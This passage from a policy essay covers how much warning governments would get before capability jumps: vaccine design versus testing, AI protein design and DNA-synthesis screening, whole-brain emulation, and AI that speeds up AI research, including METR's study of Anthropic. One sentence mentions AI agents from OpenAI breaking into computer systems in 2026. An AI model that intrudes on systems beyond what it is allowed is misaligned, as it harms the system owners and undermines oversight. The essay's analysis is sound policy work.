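Design took two of the 342 days, or 0.6%. Having the finished sequence on the first day would have saved only those two days. If design accounts for a share *d* of the total time, finishing the design beforehand can make the product arrive at most 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as fast. This limit is about 1.006 times as fast when *d* is 0.006, and ten times as fast when *d* is 0.9.

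A lot of the work was done before those two days. Researchers had already developed the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells and the chemical changes that stop the body from reacting badly to it. Work on a related virus, MERS, had also shown how to keep the crucial viral protein in the right shape. All this was design-ahead in a looser sense, and it probably saved years. The new vaccines still took most of a year, compared with about four years for the fastest earlier vaccine, developed for mumps in the 1960s.

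Better design could not have removed most of the remaining delay. In the final trial, researchers gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then waited for enough of them to catch the virus. The first results came after 112 days and were based on 95 infections. The US government paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing overlapped with the trials. Even so, only about 3 million Americans had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine by the end of the year, against a government target of 20 million.

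Some technologies could come into use in less than eleven months. Regulators demand unusually strong evidence before they let healthy people take a new medicine, but a factory can adopt a new machine part much sooner. A government in an arms race might also use a weapon after very little testing, so the products Drexler worried about most could face the shortest delays.

### Can a computer do the testing?

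Testing would take much less time if engineers could do it in simulation. Progress with proteins is a good measure of how close engineers are to doing this, because Drexler expected molecular engineering to begin with proteins. In 1986 he wrote that the best computer programs couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins fairly well, and other systems propose entirely new proteins.

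Many of these projects design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is often the first thing a drug has to do. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports 29 binders confirmed in laboratory tests, a success rate of 82.9%. The best results were for small proteins aimed at PD-L1, a molecule that some tumours use to avoid the immune system. The project also designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against a different target. Nine met the production requirements for testing, and four of those bound to the target.

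Harder targets have much lower success rates. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a search for binders to GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An earlier attempt with 30 designs had found none. This time the AI system was allowed up to 1,000 designs, from which the team selected 90. The laboratory was able to produce and test 89 of them. Nine bound to GM2A, which is a success for a target with no previously reported designed binder, but the other 80 failed.

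*ProtDBench* (2026) shows more directly how far a computer can replace the laboratory. It ran a second checking program on designs that had already passed one computer filter, then compared the output with known laboratory results. Depending on the target, only 30% to 62% of the designs that passed the second check had bound to it in the laboratory. The checks save a lot of work by discarding poor designs, but they can't yet replace the experiment.

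Binding is also an easier test than a working machine or medicine would have to pass. If a machine needed ten different parts and each had an 82.9% chance of working, there would be only about a 15% chance that all ten worked on the first try. A drug must also reach the right tissue without harming the patient.

The gap between designing and making can be even wider for materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, and that laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Most of the others may have no use, and some may be impossible to make in practice. So the number of finished designs is a poor measure of an overhang unless somebody knows what share would work.

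Protein engineering is unlikely to produce the kind of jump Drexler described, because bacteria can already make many proteins. Laboratories can make and test promising designs as they appear, so a large stock of designs is less likely to build up while engineers wait for one missing tool. Much better simulation could still speed up the field a lot. It would help even more with machines that nobody can yet build, because engineers could remove most of the bugs beforehand.

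### Watching the designs and controlling what gets built

Design work can give a government early warning of what people intend to build, but it is a much weaker guide to when they will be able to build it. To judge the timing, officials would have to track progress in the tools needed to build it. With molecular machines, they could ask specialists each year how reliably laboratories can place molecules, and whether any device can make its own parts. How fast a device can copy itself would be especially important. If the number of devices doubled every month, a government might have time to use powers it already had, but if it doubled every three hours, a law would have to be in force before the first copy was made.

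Drexler complained that long-range planners left molecular manufacturing out of their models through "habit and inertia". By 2015 he accepted that policy ideas would struggle to win political support until more people thought the technology feasible. Open Philanthropy suggested monitoring progress and possibly postponing detailed policy research until there was more agreement. That seems sensible, because a few specialists can monitor the field cheaply and nobody yet knows which machines a detailed law would have to cover. But monitoring would miss a secret programme, which is one reason Drexler favoured open international development.

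Governments will usually find it easier to control building than design. A design is a file that people can copy and hide, whereas building takes equipment, materials and often an outside supplier. In biology, these suppliers include companies that make DNA from sequences their customers send. Cells can then use the DNA to make the protein it codes for. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have checked their customers' identities and compared orders with known dangerous sequences.

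A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A law could require every supplier to screen orders, so that customers refused by one company couldn't go to another.

AI design tools also make screening harder because they can propose proteins that might work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The screening programs missed many of the redesigned sequences at first, but after an update they caught about 97% of those judged most likely to work. The team didn't make the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

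Screening by suppliers will also become less effective if more laboratories buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Manufacturers could build the checks into the machines, which would then resemble the limited assemblers of 1991. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler made a similar suggestion for nanofactories, his later name for assembler-based factories. He said they should at first be able to make only a narrow range of safe products, which their makers could carefully widen over time. He admitted that existing policy had no effective way to stop someone from independently developing an unrestricted nanofactory.

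For useful products, governments should do the opposite and shorten the steps that follow design. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days, only two of which were spent on design, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from trials, manufacturing and approval.

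## How much warning would brain emulation give?

A brain emulation would be software, so governments would find it hard to control once it existed. They would have to do most of their preparation before the first human emulation, and how much time they had would depend on the order in which researchers solved the remaining problems.

### Scanning, translating and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop of specialists in Oxford, sets out those problems and divides the work into three steps.

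The first is to scan a brain. The methods they thought most practical destroy it, because technicians harden the tissue with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A human brain of 1.2 litres contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take about a billion terabytes.

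The second step is to translate the images into a model. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where one neuron passes signals to another, and identifies each cell's type. The modellers also need equations for how each part responds to its inputs and how it changes as the brain learns.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis is that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it produces thought, as long as the parts and their rules are right. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Drexler's sudden nanotechnology, had made the same point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He compared emulation to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which programmers can do without understanding the program if they know its language. The hypothesis could be false. If the behaviour of single molecules affects thought in ways that no simpler rule captures, a model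 would have to include those molecules, and the computing power required might be out of reach.

The last step is to run the model, which takes a powerful computer with a lot of memory. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body, because people who lose all sensation start to think less clearly within days.

### From worms to humans

Researchers have gone furthest with small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the connections | Best model so far |
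|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Basic models of all the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete since 2024 | Basic model of the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Incomplete | Models of single regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny samples | Whole-brain simulation with guessed connections |

The fly's connectome, the map of its neurons and connections, includes about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the software's mistakes, according to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. In September 2026 a second team published a map of a male fly with 166,700 neurons, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The map also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

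Nobody has fully emulated the worm C. elegans, although biologists mapped its 302 neurons forty years ago. A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strong each signal is, how the connections change with learning, or how chemicals such as dopamine alter the whole network's behaviour.

For the mouse, the scan is still a large obstacle. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* claims that new methods could cut the cost to about $100 million and the time to five years. One method swells the tissue to 20 times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. Another gives each neuron its own colour, and a third uses an AI tool, PATHFINDER, to do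 much of the proofreading.

The claim depends heavily on that tool. Asimov Press reports that the tool can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or five years with 170 such processes running day and night. If each hour still required a person paid $30, proofreading alone would cost about $220 million. So the $100 million figure is plausible only if people have to check very little. That figure also covers only a map, and an emulation would need the rules as well.

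A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If costs rose in proportion to the number of neurons, a human map would cost around $120 billion at the lower price for the mouse. The nearest thing to a human model is a simulation that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024, which was more a test of computing capacity than an emulation of a particular person's brain. It had 86 billion simulated neurons and used 14,000 graphics processors, but ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

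### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Troitsky Variant traces where each part came from.

The wiring was measured, and came from the 2024 fly connectome made by a separate consortium. The rules for how the neurons behave were mostly assumed. A Berkeley group had published them in a 2024 paper whose first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. In that model, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. All neurons share the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for every cell. Other researchers had built the models of the fly's vision and body.

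Eon's own contribution was to connect these parts in a loop, so that the body's movements changed what the simulated brain sensed next. To do this, its engineers had to convert motor neuron activity into forces on the joints. The connectome doesn't include muscles or legs, so they designed this conversion themselves and partly trained it.

Reports about the fly often mention an accuracy of 91%. That figure is the share of the Berkeley paper's 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments. The predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming, and the figure doesn't measure how well Eon's fly reproduces a real one. By mid-October 2026 Eon had released technical notes and videos but no peer-reviewed paper.

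Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model works as the animal's brain does, as an experiment at the University of Washington showed. Less than three weeks after Eon's video, Bingni Brunton's group connected the wiring of a worm to a virtual fly's body through a small network it had trained to imitate a fly's walk. The "digital sphinx", as the group called it, walked convincingly, although a worm has no legs and fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly uses to control its legs.

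The distinction can easily get lost before the news reaches people who advise governments. The Observer Research Foundation's policy essay *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) credits Eon with mapping the fly's brain and calls the result a breakthrough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a much better test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. A trained conversion layer couldn't supply that memory, which would have to come from the scan.

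### Why the last step matters

Researchers are unlikely to complete all three steps at the same time, and Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the last one completed would determine how abruptly emulation arrives.

If computing power comes last, scientists will already know how to emulate a mouse before computers are powerful enough to emulate a person. The first human emulation will be slow and extremely expensive, and years will pass before ordinary companies can afford one. If understanding of the brain comes last, computers will have become cheaper while neuroscientists were stuck. After the neuroscientists' breakthrough, many copies could start running almost at once on computers that already exist.

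The table compares two invented cases. In both, the price of computing halves every two years and owners run their hardware continuously for five years.

| | Computing power comes last | Understanding comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one emulation | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| Hardware cost per hour | About $23,000 | About 2 cents |
| Emulations that $1 billion would buy | 1 | 1 million |
| Time until one costs $1 million | About 20 years | None, as it already costs less |

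The last row uses $1 million because *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) treats that as roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker, or about $23 an hour over five years. In the first case a government would have two decades between the first emulation and the first serious effect on jobs, while in the second it would have only the warning it got before the first emulation.

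Scanning could also be the last technology to be ready, and the amount of warning would then depend on what had delayed it. If existing instruments lacked the necessary resolution, one new instrument might suddenly remove the obstacle. If the instruments worked but were too slow, progress would depend on how many of them somebody was willing to buy. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this would give governments and investors more control over the timing.

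Sandberg tried to estimate which step would be last by generating 100,000 random scenarios. Computing power was last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With another set of data on past computing progress, the shares became 32%, 51% and 17%. In half of the scenarios where emulation arrived at all, it arrived before 2064. The model also allowed for huge overhangs, in which $1 million would run billions of emulations from the start, though Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take these. He described the inputs as his own guesses, so the percentages mainly show that neither computing nor neuroscience is clearly more likely to be last.

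The evidence in 2026 weakly suggests that understanding the brain will hold emulation back for longer than computing power will. The Fudan simulation suggests that computers are still too weak, but companies will keep improving them for other reasons. By contrast, Asimov Press counts only a few hundred researchers working on emulation, and decades of work have not produced an emulation of the worm, even though its nervous system is fully mapped and emulating it would need very little computing power. The longer emulation takes, the less likely it is that computing power will be what holds it back.

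80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, from a group that gives career advice, argues that emulations of simple organisms will almost certainly come first and give society time to adapt. They probably will come first, but if understanding the brain is the last step, the discovery that makes a worm emulation work might soon do the same for a mouse and then a person, and the warning could be short.

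The warning would probably still be longer than a few days, because somebody has to scan a person first. The Wellcome estimate was that 20 electron microscopes would take five years to image one mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the same method would need 48,000 microscopes for five years. Newer methods should need far fewer, but a project on even a hundredth of that scale would be hard to hide. The warning could be shorter if researchers had already scanned people and stored the data, because the emulations could then start as soon as the rules were known.

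A mouse emulation that remembers what the mouse had learned would therefore be a good point at which to require action. A law that took effect then would be early if computing power were the remaining obstacle to human emulation, but barely in time if researchers had only just understood enough about how the brain works, so it would have to be drafted beforehand.

### Is earlier safer?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived before computers get much cheaper, because cheap computers could make its arrival more abrupt. They also concluded, less confidently, that it may help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist from the start. A larger group would presumably be more varied and less likely to be dominated by copies of one person, but it would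 also put more emulated workers on the market at once.

The main conclusion depends on what a government speeds up. Funding neuroscience makes computing power more likely to come last, while funding faster chips makes that less likely. Some of the opportunity has also passed, because at the rate in the table, the same computing power would cost about 90 times less in 2026 than in 2013.

Earlier arrival also has a drawback, because it leaves less time to prepare beforehand, though more time afterwards. That is better overall if governments act mainly on what they can see, as they usually do, but worse if the first emulations do lasting harm, for instance because a company has copied somebody thousands of times before any court considers the matter.

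Eckersley and Sandberg's other condition is computer security. They thought emulation would be fairly safe if owners could protect their computing power, but much more destabilising if others could easily steal it to run large numbers of copies. They leaned towards thinking owners could protect it, and tentatively favoured open research. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 weaken that view, though two intrusions don't settle whether defenders can win in the long run. If they can't, Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning suggests that publishing the methods may be more dangerous than keeping them closed.

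### What copying does to wages

Hanson has worked on the economics of emulation since the 1990s. He starts from the fact that a skilled person takes decades to raise and train, while a copy of a trained emulation can start work at once.

Suppose a job pays $60 an hour and the hardware for one emulated worker costs $10 an hour. The first emulation to take the job earns $50 an hour more than it costs. That profit attracts others, who offer copies for $50 an hour, then $40, and so on until the wage is close to $10. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes Hanson adding two other costs to the hardware. One is training, divided among the copies. If training costs $1 million and 10,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, it adds one cent an hour. The other is whatever extra pay it takes to get copies of a second person to compete with copies of the first.

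Brain emulation could lower wages even if most people refused to be copied. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who is happy for a copy to exist as long as its life is worth living. The copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it from its wages. If a few such lawyers kept agreeing to more copies, they could lower pay across the profession. Human lawyers would have to accept the same rate, even if it didn't cover their rent and food.

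People who own shares or property would do well, because the economy would grow much faster. Today, extra machines add less and less without more workers to use them. Hanson argues in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that this limit would disappear once factories could make workers as well as machines. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he said the economy might double every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years now. At one doubling a month, it would become about a million times larger during the 20-month policy lag in the first section's example.

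Growth like that seems very unlikely in the first months. Existing computers would limit the first wave of copies, and further copies would have to wait for chip factories, which take years to build. Hanson's figure describes a later period, when emulations have rebuilt much of industry. He says he assumes little regulation because economists can predict competitive markets most reliably. He thinks only very harsh worldwide measures could prevent the fall in wages.

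An Econlib review (2016) of Hanson's *The Age of Em* accepts the technology for the sake of argument but finds the reasoning not very rigorous. Another Econlib article notes that the idea behind the wage prediction, that population grows until pay barely covers survival, has failed for humans for centuries, but argues that it would apply to minds that can be copied like software. That seems right for jobs in which one copy is as good as another. Wages would probably fall less where clients value variety or want to meet a person.

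Wages would also be a poor warning sign. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models expensive machines that at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Wages fall only later, when machines take over most jobs. A government that waited for wages to fall could take the early rise as proof that nothing was wrong.

Hanson advises people to spread their savings across assets that would gain from a sudden fall in wages. This does little for people without savings. A public fund like the one proposed for AI profits could hold such assets for everyone, if it bought its shares in time. In 1994 Hanson argued that societies would do better to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. Governments could use the tax to give human workers part of the gain, provided the emulations couldn't move to a country without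 one.

### The law on copies

No legislature has yet had to decide whether a human emulation is software or a human being, and the consequences of the two answers are very different. By default, courts would probably treat it as software, because laws on murder, employment and voting apply to human beings.

| | If the emulation is property | If it is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The owner decides | The emulation has to agree |
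| Wages | They go to the owner | They go to the emulation |
| Deletion | Like erasing a file | Possibly like killing |
| Voting | No vote | One vote for each copy, unless the law changes |

Neither column works well as it stands. An owner who had full control of a copy could make it work without pay or torture it, and Hanson worried that one stolen copy might be turned into millions of hidden slaves. But if every copy had a vote, somebody with enough computers could win an election by making more voters. In a district with 100,000 voters, 100,001 copies of one candidate would be enough. Lawmakers could give each original person one vote for all the copies to share, though copies that had lived apart for 20 years might agree on very little.

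Deleting copies raises a related problem. Hanson imagines a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each works for two hours, and then all but one are deleted. The plumber agreed to this in advance, but a copy might change its mind before then, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the earlier promise still bound it. Pausing a copy and saving its file is less final than erasing it, but somebody must pay for the storage and decide when to wake it.

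Consent is a problem even before the first emulation runs. Someone who donates their brain to research today probably isn't thinking of emulation, but a stored scan might one day be enough to emulate them. Privacy law may not protect these donors. The Observer Research Foundation recommends special protection for neural data, but its proposals deal mostly with devices that read signals from living people. The EU's main data protection law doesn't cover the dead, and anyone whose whole brain had been scanned using the methods in the roadmap would be dead.

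Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that companies are unlikely to invest in the research unless they can expect to own what they develop. A law that let emulations own themselves might therefore slow commercial work, unless investors could lend the money and recover it from the emulations' wages. Even full legal rights would not stop wages from falling, because free copies would face the same competition as owned ones.

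A short law could cover the worst gaps without settling all of this. It could forbid building or running an emulation of anyone who hadn't specifically agreed to it, and forbid deleting an emulation until a court or legislature had decided its legal status. The law would burden almost no one while no emulations existed. Animals need attention sooner, since mice will be emulated before people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. A laboratory would then have to justify a painful experiment on an emulated mouse much as it would with a real one.

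### Would advanced AI come first?

The best reason to give emulation a low priority is that other kinds of AI will probably overtake it. Asimov Press expects a human brain on a computer in the next few decades rather than the next few years, and Sandberg's middle estimate was 2064. AI developers don't have to wait for any of the three steps, because they can use any design that works, whether or not it resembles a brain. Their product would probably be cheaper too, since an emulation has to reproduce a brain's machinery in detail even when the job doesn't require it. For example, if AI could do the $60 job for $2 an hour, employers would have no reason to pay an emulated worker $10.

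Advanced AI might also speed up the neuroscience and so bring emulation sooner. Some delay would remain, because chemicals take weeks to penetrate and prepare a human brain, and laboratories would want to test their methods on mice first. But AI that solved the translation step would still create the abrupt case, in a world that had already built enormous numbers of computers to run the AI.

People might also want emulations for reasons other than cheap labour. Some hope to survive their own death, and doctors could use emulated brains to study disease. So if AI comes first, the wage problem may become less important, but the questions about consent and deletion will remain. That is a reason to draft the legal rules and leave the economic planning to whoever prepares for AI in general. Emulation would matter more if governments held back advanced AI for a long time.

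### Could the research itself do harm?

Some critics think emulation research is dangerous even if it never succeeds. They argue that researchers will understand parts of how the brain learns and reasons before anyone can emulate a whole person. AI developers could use that knowledge at once, and might build powerful AI with the brain's abilities but without a particular person's character or values. 80,000 Hours mentions the same risk and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that AI loosely based on the brain is less safe than other kinds. It adds that even a successful emulation might just mean the world has to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to more capable AI.

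In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon agrees that a world of emulations would not be stable, but suggests that emulations might make the second transition safer by helping people build safe AI. Emulations would probably start with human motives, which people have long experience of judging. This is only partly reassuring, because people can be cruel and nobody knows how a person would change after years as software. The critics also expect engineers to fill gaps in the scan with machine learning, as Eon did between the fly's neurons and its legs. The more they do this, the less reason there is to expect an emulation to have a human character.

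Another reply is that the danger is smaller than it sounds because AI has advanced very quickly with little help from detailed brain research. This is persuasive about the recent past, but the brain may still contain a method that developers would find valuable.

The risk also differs between kinds of research. The worm's history suggests that a wiring map alone reveals little about how a brain learns, and AI developers would most want to copy the rules of learning. A cautious government could therefore fund mapping and limit funding for research on those rules. But understanding would then be the last step, which would make a sudden arrival more likely.

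## How far could AI that improves AI shorten the time to respond?

AI research happens mostly on computers, where AI can do some of the work and developers can use the results immediately in the next round. By contrast, layoffs depend on employers' decisions, new materials depend on laboratories, and brain emulation depends on scanners. How much time a government has to respond to self-improving AI depends on whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

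### Good's argument and a simple model

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

His argument doesn't settle how fast this would happen. A machine that needed 50 years to design its successor would also fit it, and governments would then have plenty of time. A simple model shows what the speed depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers, and let R be all the research done so far. The model has two rules:

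- S grows as R to the power r, so each doubling of R multiplies S by 2^r;
- the rate of new research is proportional to S, because AI does the research.

S doubles when R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the software doing the research is now twice as good. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That ratio is 0.71 at r = 2, 1 at r = 1 and 2 at r = 0.5. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

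| Doubling of S | Months at r = 2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 372 |

At r = 2, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible, so the model must break down before then, perhaps after three doublings or after twenty. At r = 1, the software improves at a steady exponential rate. At r = 0.5, it still improves, but five doublings take 31 years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In this simple model, that requires an r above 1.

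Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before. Progress can therefore speed up while ideas get harder to find, as long as the software improves faster than the difficulty grows.

### What the model leaves out

The model keeps the number of computers fixed. AI companies buy more every year, which makes progress faster than the model predicts. But computers also limit the research, because developers test most ideas by training an AI system and measuring its performance. An AI system that has ideas ten times as fast can't test them ten times as fast on the same chips, and a large training run can take months however clever its designer is.

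The model also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people did, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. The whole project then runs about 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09)). As with design-ahead, the remaining work limits the speedup. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only ten times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on the last few tasks that only people can do and on the order in which AI learns to do them.

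Finally, r is unlikely to stay constant. It should fall as developers use up the easier improvements. Software can't do useful work without computation, so improvements must eventually run out, though nobody knows how close that limit is.

In September 2026, a group of researchers that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on AI that improves AI. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they describe a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. But they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent it.

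### A century of progress in a decade

Technological progress could become much faster even if AI never improved itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century of technical progress in a few years. Today the world's research effort grows slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. AI research effort can grow much faster, because companies can buy more chips and human engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Once AI could replace scientists in most fields, total research effort would grow as fast as AI research effort.

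Suppose, with invented numbers, that making progress ten times as fast takes a thousand times as much research effort, because good ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. If AI effort began equal to human effort and grew tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times as large after three years. A century of progress would then take a decade. The growth in this example comes from investment and human engineering, so it doesn't require r to be above 1.

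The argument is weakest where progress depends on experiments. AI could do a thousand times as much thinking about a vaccine, but a trial would still have to wait just as long for volunteers to catch the virus. So the argument is strongest for mathematics, software and anything engineers can simulate well, and weaker for medicine and construction. It also assumes that AI can replace scientists at choosing what to work on as well as at solving problems that others have set.

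Legislatures would still work at their old speed. If a century of progress happened in a decade, the 39 months that the EU took to pass the AI Act would contain as much technical change as 32 ordinary years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, including on new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the rights of digital beings. Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation could both arrive during such a decade, so a government might face several capability jumps at once.

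MacAskill and Moorhouse think a government can sometimes leave these decisions until it has a much more capable AI to advise it, but not always, because some problems will arrive before the advice does and some opportunities will have closed by then.

### What the early measurements found

The best-known early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In spring 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

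By early 2026 most observers thought AI was speeding up work at the leading companies, but they disagreed about how much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found its conclusion inadequately supported, criticising the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

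Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, though others at METR disagreed. In a standard type of economic model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives twice the research (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa had to assume that a line of code was as useful as before, but AI may write longer programs to do the same job.

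In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had probably not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

A month later Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development AI was doing. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

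Anthropic calculated this figure from internal documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged two weaknesses: the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge work that AI produced.

The 26% is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude had done that share of the work instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice, Claude also helps with most of the rest, but people still have to check its work.

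Two measurements are too few to show where the share is heading. If it rises by another 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, and the February 2026 figure was 1%, the share will reach about 92% on the same date. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

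Later in September, Anthropic estimated in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, thezvi reports. In the document for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7. Both estimates were below two, the level at which progress counts as dramatically accelerated under Anthropic's policy.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It wrote in an updated S-1, the filing American companies must make before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic had a legal reason to warn investors, though some of them may have read the warning as good news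 about the product.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a few days later, was the first detailed outside study of the question. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true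 figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can mark the answer.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The guess helps to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's earlier statements, because progress can be close to double its old rate even if AI's own contribution is well short of doubling it. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, and AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

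Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about another model a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

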